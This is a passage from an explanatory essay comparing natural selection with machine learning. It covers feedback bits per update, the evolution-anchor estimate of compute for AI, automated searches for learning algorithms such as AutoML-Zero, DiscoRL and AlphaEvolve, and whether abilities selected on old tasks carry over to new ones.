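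A language model gets far more feedback from each training update than selection gets from a generation. If the model gave the correct next token a probability of one in eight, seeing that token supplies log<sub>2</sub>(8) = 3 bits. At that rate, an update on 4 million tokens, a plausible number for a large model, supplies about 12 million bits. Some of those bits are useless because they come from details nobody could predict, such as the name a novelist chooses for a character, but a great many are useful.

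Reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit of information per attempt, even if the attempt takes 10,000 tokens. Training to predict 10,000 tokens of text would supply about 30,000 bits.

Selection yields even less information relative to the amount of experience involved. When half of the offspring breed, each life supplies at most one bit of information about the genome. The bound of Hledík and colleagues grows with the population because many individuals live at the same time, but two animals that die of the same defect mostly supply the same information.

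Selection and reinforcement learning have one advantage over prediction, because the few bits they provide are directly about success. A model can get better at predicting text by learning millions of details that never help it finish a task. A capable model may also need only a little feedback to improve, because choosing the best of 1,000 strategies it already has takes about 10 bits. Developing those strategies from scratch would take far more, which is one reason to pretrain a model before rewarding it for results.

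### Few bits from many lives

A small amount of stored information can take a huge number of attempts to find, depending on the feedback from each attempt. A random 40-bit password fits in five bytes, but guessing it can take a trillion attempts if the only feedback is whether the whole guess is right. If each attempt also reveals how many bits are correct, about 40 attempts are enough, because changing one bit at a time shows the correct value of each.

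Evolution usually gets something between those two kinds of feedback. A partly improved eye is useful, so selection can often keep one improvement before the next appears. But each improvement still takes many births. Suppose that changing one particular letter of the genome to another particular letter would give carriers 1 per cent more offspring. With one copying error per 100 million letters, the right mutation appears roughly once in 100 million births. Most new mutations, even helpful ones, vanish by chance while they are rare. A standard result in population genetics gives a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage about a 2 per cent chance of spreading. The population therefore needs some 5 billion births on average to gain this one change, which supplies 2 bits of information.

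Much of selection also preserves information already in the genome rather than adding more. Copying errors continually damage working genes, and selection removes the damaged versions when the animals carrying them die or fail to breed.

So evolution could have tested a vast number of lives to produce a 35-kilobyte result. The size of the result gives little evidence of how much computation the search used, as Byrnes's argument about computationally demanding trials also implies, so the computation needs a separate estimate.

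### Rebuilding the evolution anchor

The evolution anchor is an estimate of the computation needed for AI, taken from all the computation done by nervous systems over evolutionary history. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, included one of about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP in a 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. We can rebuild her total from three rounded factors:

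| Factor | Rough value |
| --- | --- |
| Time since early nervous systems | 1 billion years, or 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> seconds |
| Animals alive at any moment, mostly tiny ones such as worms | 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Computation per animal | 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP per second |
| Product | 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP |

The first factor, time, is the most certain, because nervous systems are certainly more than 500 million years old and probably not much more than a billion. The second, the number of animals, could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, especially for the distant past. The third is the amount of arithmetic needed to reproduce what a worm's 302 nerve cells do. It depends on a judgement about how much of the cells' chemistry matters, so this estimate could also be wrong by a large factor.

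Shulman and Bostrom's estimate shows how much these choices matter. They assumed that about 10<sup>25</sup> nerve cells are alive at any moment, mainly in insects. A very simple simulation of a nerve cell takes about 1,000 FLOP per second, so simulating them all for a billion years would take about 3 × 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP. This is a thousand times the total in the table, because their estimate includes about 30 times as many nerve cells and about 30 times as much computation for each one.

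They gave a range because nobody knows how detailed the simulation would have to be. To repeat evolution within a year, a computer would have to perform between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> FLOP in total. Cotra's figure is near the lower end.

One human life takes far less computation than evolution did. Estimates of the brain's computing speed span several powers of ten. At a middling estimate, the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, a brain would do 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The largest published estimate for an AI training run is Epoch AI's figure of about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for xAI's Grok 4. Companies rarely disclose these numbers, and newer models may have used more.

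| Process | Rough total in FLOP | Compared with the largest published training estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A brain over about 32 years | 10<sup>24</sup> | 500 times smaller |
| Largest published training estimate | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | – |
| Cotra's evolution anchor | 10<sup>41</sup> | 200 trillion times larger |

Developers have therefore already used several hundred lifetimes' worth of computation to train one model. If a brain's learning algorithm were available and ran efficiently on computers, much less would be enough to train something like an adult. If training also has to do evolution's work, it would probably take more computation, but the anchor doesn't show how much more, because gradient descent may do that work with far less computation than selection did.

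If training computation kept growing fivefold each year, it would reach the evolution anchor in about 20 years, or about 24 at fourfold growth. Neither rate can continue that long on spending alone. If a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs $500 million, to take an illustrative figure, a run at the anchor would cost 10<sup>23</sup> dollars at the same price per operation, or roughly a billion years of the world's current economic output. Even if spending rose a thousandfold, to $500 billion, computation would have to become 200 billion times cheaper. That would take about 37 doublings of computation per dollar, or 75 years at one doubling every two years. The 20-year figure, which extends the present trend, is therefore a poor forecast of when anyone could repeat evolution.

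### Whether the anchor constrains anything

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that evolution and engineers use computation so differently that the amount evolution needed can't be used to predict the amount engineers will need. Similarly, a human brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also argued that AI will require less computation as researchers learn more, so a fixed number from biology can't predict when it will arrive.

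This is a strong objection to using the anchor as a best guess. The evolution of worms is no reason to expect that AI will need 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP rather than 10<sup>30</sup>. A better learning algorithm could lower the requirement by any number of powers of ten, and anyone who considers the anchor a likely requirement has to assume that researchers won't find one.

Holden Karnofsky, who was then also at Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's framework is more useful for setting bounds than for picking a date. On this reading, the evolution anchor is a generous upper bound. If a search as crude as natural selection found general intelligence with 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, people with that much computation and some skill should be able to find it too. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's point that insights reduce the requirement, because an upper bound still holds when someone finds a method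 that needs less computation.

The bound also assumes that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck, which is hard to judge because of observation selection effects. It further assumes that engineers would need computation only for the nervous systems.

Evolution tested organisms in the real world, so no computation was needed to simulate food, weather, predators or physics, or to work out the consequences of each animal's actions. Cotra's total counts only the computation in the animals' nervous systems. Engineers who repeated the process on computers would also have to calculate what happens when a simulated worm pushes against simulated soil. If that took only a million FLOP per second for each worm, simulating the surroundings would take a hundred times as much computation as simulating the nervous systems, and the total would rise to more than 10<sup>43</sup> FLOP. A world with rivals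 and prey detailed enough to reward intelligence might take far more, though nobody knows how much detail evolution needed.

Real robots would avoid the computation needed for simulation, but they would take as long as animals did to go through a billion years of experience. Developers mostly choose environments that need less computation. Text already records a great deal about the world, so a model can learn from it without a simulation of what it describes. A computer can check a proof or run a program in seconds. These environments make large searches practical, but they test only a small part of the abilities animals needed to survive.

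## What automated searches for learning algorithms have found

Nobody can repeat evolution in full, but a much smaller search could design parts of a learner. Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019) argues that such searches are more likely than human designers to produce the first general AI. AI-GAs, or "AI-generating algorithms", are programs that start simple and discover how to build an intelligent system. They would search over the architecture of a neural network (its parts and how they connect), the learning algorithm that trains it, and the environments it learns in. Clune thinks designing the environments is the hardest part to automate, and in 2019 hardly anyone had tried.

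On what he calls the manual path, researchers invent the building blocks of intelligence and then combine them. His partial list of possible blocks, such as attention and planning, has nearly sixty entries, while the most ambitious systems he cites combine about six to thirteen. A block that works well with some blocks can fail with others, and he doubts that small teams publishing a few papers a year are set up to combine dozens of them.

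Clune backs search for two main reasons. The first is the history of computer vision, where people initially wrote rules by hand, then designed features such as edge detectors and let a program learn how to use them. From about 2012 they let networks learn the features too, which worked better. He expects learning algorithms to go the same way, from designed by hand to learned. But people still wrote the algorithm that trained the vision networks. His second reason is that natural selection has already produced general intelligence, though he calls it an open question whether a search could do so on the computers people will have.

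By 2019 automated searches had also found architectures that set records on two standard image tests. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) explain in *AutoML-Zero* why such results are weaker evidence than they seem of what a search can discover on its own. People had built the search spaces from layers they already knew to work, so good designs were common, and choosing at random often did nearly as well as an advanced search.

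### Starting from empty programs

Real and colleagues tried to build as little human knowledge as possible into their search. It generated short programs with three parts: one sets up the memory, one makes a prediction, and one uses the right answer to change the memory. The programs could use 65 operations, such as multiplying a number by a vector. The researchers chose operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, and left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning.

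All the programs start empty. In each cycle, the search deletes the oldest program in the population, picks about ten others at random, and copies the best of them. It then usually makes a random change to the copy, such as inserting an instruction or altering a constant. To score a program, the search lets it learn from labelled examples and measures its errors on new ones.

These tests were tiny, so a single processor core could run between 2,000 and 10,000 a second. The main experiment used 10,000 processes, each on its own core, and runs typically lasted five days. Even at the slower speed, a five-day run would test about 9 trillion programs. Byrnes's argument against automated search was about trials that each take a month, about 5 billion times as long as one of these tests.

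The search had to be fast because working programs are rare. On the simple task of fitting a straight-line relationship, only one random program in 10 million did better than a standard hand-written method, even after the researchers had removed all unnecessary operations and fixed the program's length to match a known solution. Evolution found good programs five times as often as random guessing. Its advantage grew on harder tasks, and when the relationship wasn't a straight line, random guessing found no good programs.

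In one experiment, the programs had to imitate a small "teacher" network with random parameters. When the search used only one teacher, the winning program contained a copy of that teacher's parameters. When it used many, such as 100, no fixed set of numbers could fit them all, so the program had to learn each teacher's parameters from examples. The search then produced a two-layer neural network trained by backpropagation, although nobody had built the concept of a gradient into the search. Using many teachers is a small-scale answer to Byrnes's question about how training could reward learning over prior knowledge. Thomas Miconi has since evolved networks that learn a task they never encountered during their evolution.

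But the researchers had again limited the operations to those that such a network needs, and set the program's length to suit. They loosened both restrictions for the main experiment, in which programs learned to distinguish two kinds of object in small photographs. The best program scored 84.1 per cent on new images, against 82.2 per cent for a hand-designed two-layer network that had received the same total computation for tuning. It also beat that network on three other image collections, by 0.4 to 3 percentage points.

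The winning program added noise to its inputs, multiplied pairs of inputs together, rescaled its gradients and summed its parameters during training. All of these resemble techniques researchers already used. The program needed human help to work on new tasks, because evolution sometimes produced an expression that happened to equal a good setting for the original tasks. The researchers had to find these expressions and replace each with a tunable constant.

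### A search space that contained the answer

Searches become much slower when each candidate has to train an agent. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) searched for loss functions, the formulas that a reinforcement-learning agent tries to minimise. Each formula could contain up to 20 operations. The search ran on 300 processors for about 72 hours and evaluated around 20,000 formulas, or roughly one per processor-hour. It dropped any formula that failed to teach an agent to balance a pole on a cart, and scored the rest by the average reward that agents earned while learning.

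Starting from random formulas, the search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, one of the central ideas in the field. An agent keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of how much reward it can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. That estimate should equal the reward *r* that it receives next plus the value of its best option afterwards, slightly discounted because it lies in the future. The loss is the squared mismatch:

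(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − [*r* + *γ* × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)])²,

where *γ* is the discount, *s*′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. When the search used only the pole-balancing task, it found a version with no discount. It found the standard formula after the researchers added a task about landing a spacecraft.

Byrnes doesn't count this as an invention. The researchers wanted a search space that could express existing algorithms, so they made sure it included temporal-difference learning. He calculates that a formula in this space contains at most 104 bits, a tiny part of the whole learning program.

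But 104 bits allow about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> formulas, and the search found a good one after trying at most about 20,000. Many formulas may be equally good, and partial improvements can guide a search, but an answer isn't easy to find just because the search space contains it.

The search also found formulas that nobody had deliberately included. For these runs, Co-Reyes and colleagues started from DQN, an existing algorithm that uses the loss above. One result, DQNReg, adds 0.1 × *Q*(*s*, *a*) to that loss. DQN tends to overestimate how well things will go, and the extra term lowers its estimates. Although the search had used only simple grid puzzles, DQNReg beat DQN on all four Atari games reported. On *Road Runner*, for example, it scored about 65,500, compared with 39,500 for DQN. Four games is a small sample, however, and the DQN scores came from earlier publications. Researchers had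 also recently proposed related corrections, so the search arrived at an idea that people were already exploring.

Later searches covered much larger spaces. *Evolving Pareto-Optimal Actor-Critic Algorithms for Generalizability and Stability* (2022) allowed formulas with up to 80 operations. That gives about 10<sup>400</sup> possible formulas, so specifying one takes about 1,300 bits. This search, too, could start from a known algorithm instead of random formulas.

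### A rule in the form of a network

In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) searched for a whole update rule, the rule by which an agent changes its parameters. They called it an open question whether a search could find alternatives to basic concepts such as temporal-difference learning. Many of the same researchers at Google DeepMind published a larger attempt in *Nature* in 2025. On its project page, *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) describe a rule called DiscoRL that is a neural network instead of an equation.

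This "meta-network" takes an agent's predictions and rewards as input, and outputs the loss that the agent should minimise. It begins with random parameters, so at first agents learn nothing useful from it. Hundreds of agents then learn in different environments, all using the same meta-network. The researchers measure how well the agents do, use gradient descent to improve the meta-network, and repeat.

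Computing the gradient requires tracing the rule's effect through the agents' learning, which takes so much computation that the researchers had to develop several techniques to make it practical. The search keeps improving a single rule rather than trying out thousands of separate candidates.

The DiscoRL rule also worked well in environments that weren't used to find it. A version discovered on 57 Atari games successfully trained agents in two other collections of games without further changes. The researchers then added those collections to the search and tested the new version on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which have very different inputs and actions. Across these benchmarks, DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing algorithms. It improved as the search included more numerous and varied environments, which supports Clune's view that environments matter.

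DiscoRL is harder for Byrnes to dismiss than a 104-bit formula. A network's parameters can hold far more information than that, and people can't read the learning rule from them as they can with DQNReg. Each agent also makes some predictions whose meaning the researchers left open. After training, these predictions carried information about the future, such as upcoming large rewards and how uncertain the agent would be about its next moves. But people still designed the agents and the meta-network, chose the environments, and had the agents learn by gradient descent.

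### Blind search over language models

Other researchers have gone back to blind search, but they apply it to models that have already learned a great deal. In 2025 Xin Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies to fine-tune language models with up to 8 billion parameters. At each step they made 30 copies of a model, added small random numbers to every parameter in each copy, and scored the copies' answers. They then moved the model's parameters towards those of the copies that had scored higher. This method beat the usual reinforcement-learning methods on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target.

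It is surprising that 30 copies were enough. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula in *An Educated Guess* gives a gradient estimated from 30 trials a squared error of about 33 million times the squared length of the true gradient. Thirty copies were probably enough because pretraining had left the model close to many good solutions, so most of this error lay in directions that barely affected its answers. A network with random parameters would not have this advantage.

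*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* introduces a method that makes far larger populations practical. Much of the computing resources each copy needs go to its random changes. Changing a layer with a table of 4,000 by 4,000 parameters normally takes 16 million random numbers. The method instead draws two lists of 4,000 and multiplies them together to fill the table, so it needs only 8,000. Each change is much less varied, but averaging over many copies restores the variety. The researchers used the method to improve the reasoning of pretrained models, with results similar to those of a standard method. They also trained a small language model from scratch with populations in the hundreds of thousands. That model used only whole numbers, which makes ordinary backpropagation awkward.

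In *Evolutionary System 2 Reasoning*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the bolder claim that evolution can bring out reasoning ability that a model already has. They evolved a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 7 billion parameters on 15 puzzles from the first ARC benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a hidden rule has changed them, and the solver must apply the same rule to another grid. For each puzzle, the search ran for 12 generations of 1,000 variants and scored each variant by how closely its answer matched the correct one. The average score rose from about 0.60 to 0.86, compared with 0.74 for OpenAI's GPT-5.

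The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. The search started afresh for each puzzle and selected variants by how close they came to that puzzle's correct answer, the same measure the researchers used for the final score. A search that can check its guesses against the answer can find it by trial and error without learning how to solve puzzles. The evolved models also gave a completely correct answer to only three of the 15 puzzles, which the average score doesn't show. GPT-5 solved the same number, though the researchers ran it at its "minimal" reasoning setting and told it to output only the answer. The researchers leave evolving one model on many puzzles at once to future work.

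### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, evolves computer programs, using a language model to propose the changes. One of its best-known results is a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices (tables of numbers) using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The schoolbook method uses 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 uses 49 when applied twice.

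To begin, a person supplies a working program and a second program that scores it. In this case, the starting program used gradient descent to look for multiplication recipes, and its score depended on how few multiplications its recipes needed. The person also marks which parts of the program AlphaEvolve may change. A cycle then runs as follows:

1. AlphaEvolve chooses a parent from its database of earlier programs, along with a few other good programs to serve as inspiration.
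2. It puts their code and scores into a prompt and asks one of Google's Gemini models for an improvement.
3. The model replies with specific edits, each giving some lines to find and the lines that should replace them. It might change how the search for recipes starts, for example, or add noise to help it out of a dead end.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the scoring program. It can use quick tests first, so that a broken program wastes little time.
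5. It stores the new program and its score. The database keeps some unusual programs as well as the highest scorers, because a later edit may combine their ideas.

The overall process resembles natural selection, except for the source of the variation.

### Mutations that draw on human knowledge

Mutations in DNA are random with respect to what the organism needs. The edits in AutoML-Zero were random in the same way, and most of them either broke the program or made no difference. A language model, by contrast, is trained on many programs and textbooks, so when an optimiser keeps getting stuck, the model can suggest remedies that people have used for similar problems.

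Suppose, for illustration, that one in 10 million random edits improves a program, compared with one in a hundred edits proposed by a language model. Finding a useful random edit takes about 23 bits of information, all of which must come from testing. With the language model, testing has to supply fewer than 7 bits, because the model's knowledge supplies the other 16 or so. The search therefore needs 100,000 times fewer trials. DeepMind reports that thousands of proposals are enough for AlphaEvolve, whereas its earlier system, FunSearch, used millions from a smaller model. AutoML-Zero tried trillions of programs, though on a different problem.

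AlphaEvolve's efficiency is poor evidence about how hard it was for evolution to find anything, because its proposals come from a model pretrained on text that people wrote over centuries. Each proposal also takes far more computation than a random edit, but that matters little when testing is slow. If each trial of a new learning algorithm took a month, as Byrnes expects, cutting the number of trials from millions to thousands would justify almost any amount of computation per proposal.

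Rediscoveries are also weaker evidence when a language model proposes the changes. AutoML-Zero had no description of backpropagation to copy, so it is informative that the search found it. A Gemini model was trained on many explanations of backpropagation, so it would prove nothing if the model produced it. To show that such a search has discovered something, researchers need a result that was not in the model's training data.

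*Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes a later project that comes closer to this standard, in which DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to search for algorithms that learn to play games with hidden information, such as poker. A standard approach is to play repeatedly, record how much better each alternative move would have done (its "regret"), and shift towards the moves with the most accumulated regret. AlphaEvolve found a new variant, VAD-CFR, which discounts old regrets by an amount that depends on how unstable recent ones have been. VAD-CFR outperformed the best existing methods, and the curator's summary of the paper describes some of its mechanisms as non-intuitive, but it is still a variant of a method that people invented. AI systems that carry out whole research projects take this kind of search much further.

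### Known methods and new ones

The searches differ too much for their results to be ranked. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, report a severe lack of comparisons even within reinforcement learning.

| Search | What it varied | Candidates | Signal | What people supplied | Results outside the search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
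| AutoML-Zero | Short programs made from basic operations | About 9 trillion at the slower speed | Accuracy on small tasks | The three-part layout and the operations | Worked on other image collections after retuning |
| Co-Reyes and colleagues | Loss formulas with up to 20 operations | About 20,000 | Average reward while learning | The rest of the learning program and, for the best results, DQN | Worked on four Atari games |
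| DiscoRL | The parameters of a network that sets the loss | One rule, repeatedly adjusted | A gradient of the agents' performance | The agents, gradient descent and the environments | Worked in very different games |
| Qiu and colleagues | The parameters of a pretrained model | 30 per step | Score on a task | A pretrained model | Worked on new problems of the same kind |
| *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* | The parameters of language models | Up to hundreds of thousands per step | Score on a task, or prediction error | The network design and, for reasoning, a pretrained model | Worked on similar problems |
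| AlphaEvolve | Marked parts of a program | Typically thousands | Any score a program can compute | A starting program, a scoring program and a pretrained model | Varies: a recipe for four-by-four tables works for all of them |
| Ma and colleagues | The parameters of a pretrained model | 12,000 per puzzle | Closeness to the correct answer | A pretrained model and the answer | Not tested |

Qiu and colleagues, *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* and Ma and colleagues all changed a model's parameters with a fixed, human-written rule. Their results therefore show how well blind search can train a network, but not whether it can find a better learning algorithm.

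The searches that did change the learning algorithm have mostly rediscovered or improved known methods. One finding from AutoML-Zero may be an exception. When the task had ten classes instead of two, 24 of 30 runs calculated the size of each learning step from the average of the network's own parameters. No run in the comparison group did so, and Real and colleagues don't know why it helps. But the runs that did this still learned by gradient descent.

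DiscoRL is the strongest candidate for having found a new principle, because its agents learned to predict quantities that nobody had specified. The case would be stronger if researchers could extract a general idea from the meta-network, state it in words or equations, and use it in their own algorithms. People can state the idea behind temporal-difference learning this way, which is why they can apply it to problems its inventors never considered.

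*Automating AI Research* (Kirsch, 2025) describes a trade-off in how much human-designed structure a search keeps. Keeping more structure, such as backpropagation, lets the search find rules that work on very different tasks but excludes some algorithms. With less structure, it could find more unusual algorithms, but it must rely on varied training data to make them general. Much meta-learning work has produced systems that adapt quickly to tasks like those they trained on but poorly to others. One of Kirsch's methods finds networks that, after the search, learn without calculating gradients or changing their parameters, though they still share parameters in a pattern he designed.

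So far, the results fit Byrnes's prediction that people will design most of the learning algorithm and let a search improve parts of it. They are weaker evidence against Clune, because none of these searches attempted everything he proposed. An AI-generating algorithm would also have to invent its own tasks and make them harder as its learners improved, but people chose or built the tasks in all of these searches.

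## Whether selection on old tasks yields ability on new ones

Our ancestors had to find food, avoid predators, raise children and get along with one another, but none of them had more children because they could solve equations or debug a program. Yet a teenager can learn to do both, with almost the same genome as a hunter-gatherer of 50,000 years ago. Anyone who hopes to get general intelligence by selecting or training a system on a limited set of tasks is counting on ability to carry over to new tasks in a similar way.

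### Three explanations for algebra and programming

One explanation for why people can learn new skills such as programming and algebra is that selection found a general learning algorithm, which works on almost anything that has a pattern. Another is that new skills reuse abilities that evolved for other purposes, as when a programmer relies on memory for places, language and planning. Culture may also explain much of this ability, because it breaks algebra into small pieces that an ordinary brain can learn one at a time. These explanations are compatible, but they make different predictions.

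| Explanation | What selection supplied | What makes a new task easy to learn | What people should manage without teaching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General learning | A way of learning that suits almost any task | A simple pattern, whatever the task is about | A good deal, given time and feedback |
| Reuse | Particular abilities, such as recognising shapes or judging quantities | Resemblance to an old task | Tasks close to the old ones |
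| Culture | The ability to learn from other people | Good lessons in a good order | Very little |

These explanations also have different consequences for AI. If selection found one general algorithm, engineers may need only that algorithm. If people handle new tasks by reusing a large collection of abilities, engineers may have to reproduce many of them. And if people's ability to handle new tasks comes mostly from culture, an AI that can read already has access to much of what it needs.

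A well-known puzzle about four cards gives some support to reuse. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that a card with a vowel must have an even number on its back. The cards show a vowel, a consonant, an even number and an odd number. To test the rule, you need to turn over the vowel and the odd number, but most people choose wrongly. If the rule is instead that anyone drinking beer must be an adult, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the child. A learner that used only the logic, which is the same in both versions, should find them equally hard. But people also have lifelong practice with rules about who may do what, so the difference could come from practice as well as evolution.

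Reading seems to reuse brain circuits that evolved for other tasks. It is only a few thousand years old, yet it depends on much the same patch of visual cortex across literate people, close to areas that respond to faces and objects. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene calls this reuse "neuronal recycling".

Arithmetic draws on both reused abilities and culture. Speakers of Mundurukú, an Amazonian language with words for exact numbers only up to about five, can roughly compare large groups of dots but do poorly at exact arithmetic with larger numbers. Rough comparison is an old ability that many animals share, while exact arithmetic seems to need tools learned from other people, such as counting words.

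### Sutskever's argument from recent skills

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company SSI, argued for general learning in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He thinks today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and asked whether evolution could explain the difference.

Sutskever thinks people may have inherited extremely good priors for vision and movement, because animals have needed both for hundreds of millions of years. He recalls that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although a five-year-old spends most of his time at home and sees little variety. Robots can become dexterous after a huge amount of practice in simulation, but to him it seems far out of reach to train one in the real world to pick up a new skill as quickly as a person does.

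Mathematics and programming are too recent for selection to have prepared people for them specifically. Sutskever argued that if people still learn them quickly and reliably, a complicated evolved prior probably isn't the reason, and people may have "better machine learning, period". Patel pointed out that models are already better than the average person at language, mathematics and coding. Sutskever replied that he was talking about the ability to learn. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and said that another student who does well after only 100 hours will probably have the better career.

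Comparing old and new skills is a sensible way to separate a specialised prior from a general learner, but it only works if the abilities that make up the new skills are also new. Algebra involves following rules, keeping track of what a symbol stands for and moving things from one place to another, and our ancestors did versions of all of these. Sutskever initially included language among the skills that evolution probably doesn't explain, but people may have been talking for hundreds of thousands of years, long enough for selection to have had some effect. He then emphasised mathematics and coding.

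People are also less reliable at mathematics than the argument suggests. Nearly every child learns to walk and recognise faces without lessons, while many adults never become comfortable with algebra even after years of teaching. We would expect this difference if evolved priors helped a lot with the old skills and much less with the new ones. Humans could still have a general learning ability, but one far less impressive than their vision.

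Teaching explains part of what remains. Babylonian scribes could solve some quadratic problems nearly 4,000 years ago, but mathematicians have routinely used letters for known and unknown quantities for only about 400 years. A pupil who learns the notation in a few weeks benefits from all the time it took to invent. But teaching can't be the whole explanation, because language models have read far more textbooks than any pupil, and the people who first worked out each step had nobody to teach them. A defender of the cultural explanation could reply that a teacher notices what a pupil has misunderstood, which a textbook can't do, and that each inventor added only a little.

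Reusing old abilities and learning from teachers both weaken Sutskever's argument, but people still need some general ability to learn. A pupil has to attach an old sense of quantity to new symbols, and then combine one lesson with the next. We can't tell from the argument how powerful that ability is, because nobody has measured how quickly people learn a skill without reusing old abilities or having a teacher. Sutskever adds that neurons may do more computation than people think, in which case part of the human advantage would come from computing power instead of a better algorithm.

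Sutskever also suggests that some of the advantage might come from people's value functions. In reinforcement learning, a *value function* estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and a learner driver can feel that they are driving badly before they crash. Sutskever describes a man who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage and could still speak well and solve small puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever thinks human value functions may depend on emotions that evolution hard-coded. If so, old and quite specific inherited traits help people learn new things.

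### Why a small genome might help

Sutskever thinks emotions are simple, and that this is why they still work in a world so unlike the one they evolved in. Complicated solutions can be very useful, but simple ones tend to be useful in more situations. They still fail sometimes, and his example is hunger, which guides people badly when food is plentiful.

The same reasoning may apply to the whole genome, which has room for compact rules but not for everything an adult knows. For example, a table of every product up to 1,000 times 1,000 has a million entries and still doesn't include 1,001 times 7, while the method of long multiplication fits on a page and works for numbers of any size. A search that can store only a page of information can't succeed by memorising the table.

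Learning theory gives a more exact reason to trust compact rules. Suppose that a rule gives the wrong answer in a fraction *e* of cases. The chance that it nevertheless passes *n* independent tests is at most (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. There are at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> rules that take *k* bits to write down, so the chance that any rule this bad passes every test is at most

2<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

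With about 700 tests, there is less than a 1 per cent chance that any 100-bit rule that fails in at least a tenth of cases will pass them all. At one bit per generation, selection could have added 280,000 bits to our genome since our ancestors split from the other apes, and rules of that length need about 1.8 million tests to bring the chance equally low. A short rule that has passed many tests is therefore unlikely to have done so by luck.

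This guarantee covers only new cases of the same kind as the tests. A rule that has worked on a million savannah problems will probably work on the next one, but the formula doesn't imply that it will work on algebra. This may be why, in Shuvaev and colleagues' experiments, compressed late layers specific to the old task made learning a new one slower.

A small genome can specify instincts instead of an ability to learn. Selection favours learning when fixed behaviour would soon be out of date. In the simulations in *How learning can change the course of evolution*, when the environment changed faster than the population could evolve, learning adjusted each individual's behaviour and selection made the learning more efficient.

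### Large models also generalise

The success of very large neural networks seems to contradict this. They often do well on new data even when they have more adjustable parameters than data points. Statisticians used to expect such models to overfit, which means memorising the training data, including its accidents, and doing badly on anything new. In a pattern researchers call "double descent", a model's error on new data first falls as the model grows, then rises until the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again as the model grows further.

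The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2026) applies the finding to natural selection in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*. He treats the connections among an organism's genes as parameters, its ancestors' environments as training data, and new environments as the test. An organism whose genes are richly connected should then be more likely to have found general solutions. For instance, its nervous system might recognise snakes in general, while a simpler one would recognise only the outline of a rattlesnake.

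Frank draws on three explanations of why extra parameters help:

- A large model can fit the same data in many ways, and the simple, smooth solutions take up more of the space of possible settings, so learning is more likely to reach them.
- A model with only just enough parameters has to use all of them to fit the data exactly, accidents included. Spare parameters give it room to separate the accidents from the real pattern.
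- In such a tightly fitted model, errors build up along directions in which the training data hardly varied. Extra parameters spread the errors out, so a new situation is less likely to hit one large weakness.

The first of these plausibly carries over from gradient descent to natural selection, because any search that wanders through possible settings will find large regions more often than small ones. Frank predicts that yeast should generalise better than bacteria, and that multicellular organisms should do better still. He also expects old gene circuits to generalise better than recent ones, because double descent can occur with more training as well as with greater size. But his article is theoretical and reports no data on these predictions.

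Compression and size needn't conflict in the brain, because they apply at different levels. Evolution had to work through a small genome, but that genome builds a very large brain. So a person may generalise well both because compact rules set up the learning and because the network that learns is so big. Frank's claim, however, is about gene networks, where the two do conflict. He thinks biology penalises complexity less than classical statistics does, and that extra connections are the main cause of generalisation. In simulations testing this kind of question, more connections weren't always better.

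### Evolving in a changing world

In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) asked whether a population could get better at adapting to new environments. They evolved small electronic circuits, each with four inputs and one output, by mutating the string of bits that specified each circuit's wiring. In a typical task, the output had to be on if exactly one of the first two inputs was on or exactly one of the last two was on.

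Some populations had the same goal throughout. For the others, the goal changed every 20 generations for 100,000 generations. The changing goals all had the same structure, which was to apply one test to the first pair of inputs and one to the second pair, then combine the results. A switch might replace a test for whether exactly one input in a pair was on with a test for whether the two were the same. The researchers also ran a version with RNA molecules, which had to fold into shapes made of the same few kinds of loop.

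After a few thousand generations, populations that had evolved with changing goals could often adapt to a familiar goal within one generation, through one or two mutations. Their genomes had what the researchers call genetic triggers, positions where a small change switches a whole part of the circuit from one function to another. Populations that had evolved with a fixed goal took about a dozen times as many generations to adapt and needed about five times as many mutations.

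Parter and colleagues then had the two kinds of population compete on goals that neither had seen. If their histories made no difference, each would take over in half of the contests.

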